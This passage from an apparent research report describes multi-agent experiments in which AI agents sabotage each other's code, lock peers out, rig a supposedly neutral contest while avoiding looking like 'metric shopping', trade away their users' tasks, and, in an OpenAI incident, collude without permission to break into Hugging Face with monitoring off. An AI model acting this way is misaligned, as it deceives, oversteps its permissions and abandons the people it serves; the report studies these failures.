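- truce, where all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict;
- no settlement within the four hours.

Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes. In many truces, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had "behaved badly".

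The figure for Mythos 5 makes the model look somewhat more cooperative than it was, because it records only how each conflict ended. In some episodes, a Mythos agent locked the others out before reversing this and negotiating. The lockout might matter as much as the eventual outcome to a person whose system the agents shared. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at cooperating, and can take forceful action more quickly.

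In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents made a truce by agreeing to hold a contest to find out which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set them. This resembles the skill Humphrey described of getting the better of other group members while keeping the group together. The contests also let the agents decide among themselves which user would get what they had asked for.

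Each agent had a task that the others kept undoing. Nobody had rewarded the agents for beating one another, and their instructions did not mention rivals. The situation resembles Russell's coffee robot, with another agent in place of the human who might switch the robot off. Conflicting goals can therefore be enough to produce sabotage, although the large differences between models suggest that capability or earlier training affects how an agent responds to the conflict.

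Anthropic ends by calling for training environments that exert "the kinds of social pressure that evolution exerted on us". Leibo and colleagues had hoped that such pressure would make agents more inventive, whereas Anthropic hopes it will teach them about norms and reputation. Opus 4.7 is a reason for caution, because Anthropic's attempt to make it robust against adversaries helped make it dishonest. The results would depend largely on whether agents that cheat lose their partners' trust, as they do in McNally and Jackson's model, and whether they could regain it by getting better at concealment.

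### Unsafe behaviour without rivalry

In the most serious incident of the year, OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission when they broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training them as subagents, which work under another agent's direction, contributed to the coordination by making them defer to other agents. Competition between agents had little to do with the incident.

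If OpenAI is right, the agents were too willing to go along with others, which is almost the opposite of the danger the Machiavellian analogy suggests. One agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. However, Anderson thinks agents probably found the group only if they were already looking for ways to cheat on their test. In that case, going along with others would have spread the misbehaviour but not started it. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used versions of its models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

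Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but this is unconfirmed. Anderson would consider confirmation mildly good news, because the alternative explanation is that agents learn to collude as a generally useful strategy, which would be harder to train away.

Each way of rewarding a group of agents may have side effects. Anderson expects purely cooperative training to encourage collusion, and competitive training to encourage exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents. Rewarding each agent for its contribution to a shared task might lead agents to claim credit for others' work, or to hide their own so that nobody could take it. These are predictions, but they show a conflict between aims. An agent that resists bad ideas from its peers by holding firmly to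 its own task may also resist a person who tries to correct it.

Anthropic's experiments on trust show a similar conflict. In one, an agent chose between options using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could notice when reports contradicted each other. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. In the other, four honest agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each also held private facts that together favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of cases, while groups of other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

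The groups in the second experiment had no liars and no conflict of interest. They failed because members did not share what only they knew, or did not press it once the others seemed to agree. Making agents more suspicious would help against the liar, but could make an honest dissenter even easier to ignore. Anthropic points out that people handle this with institutions such as courts and reputations, which change what each person gains by telling the truth, but agents mostly have no reputation to lose.

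Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often acted less ethically than the same model working alone. One possible reason is that each agent leaves problems for another to deal with, which could happen without any rivalry between them.
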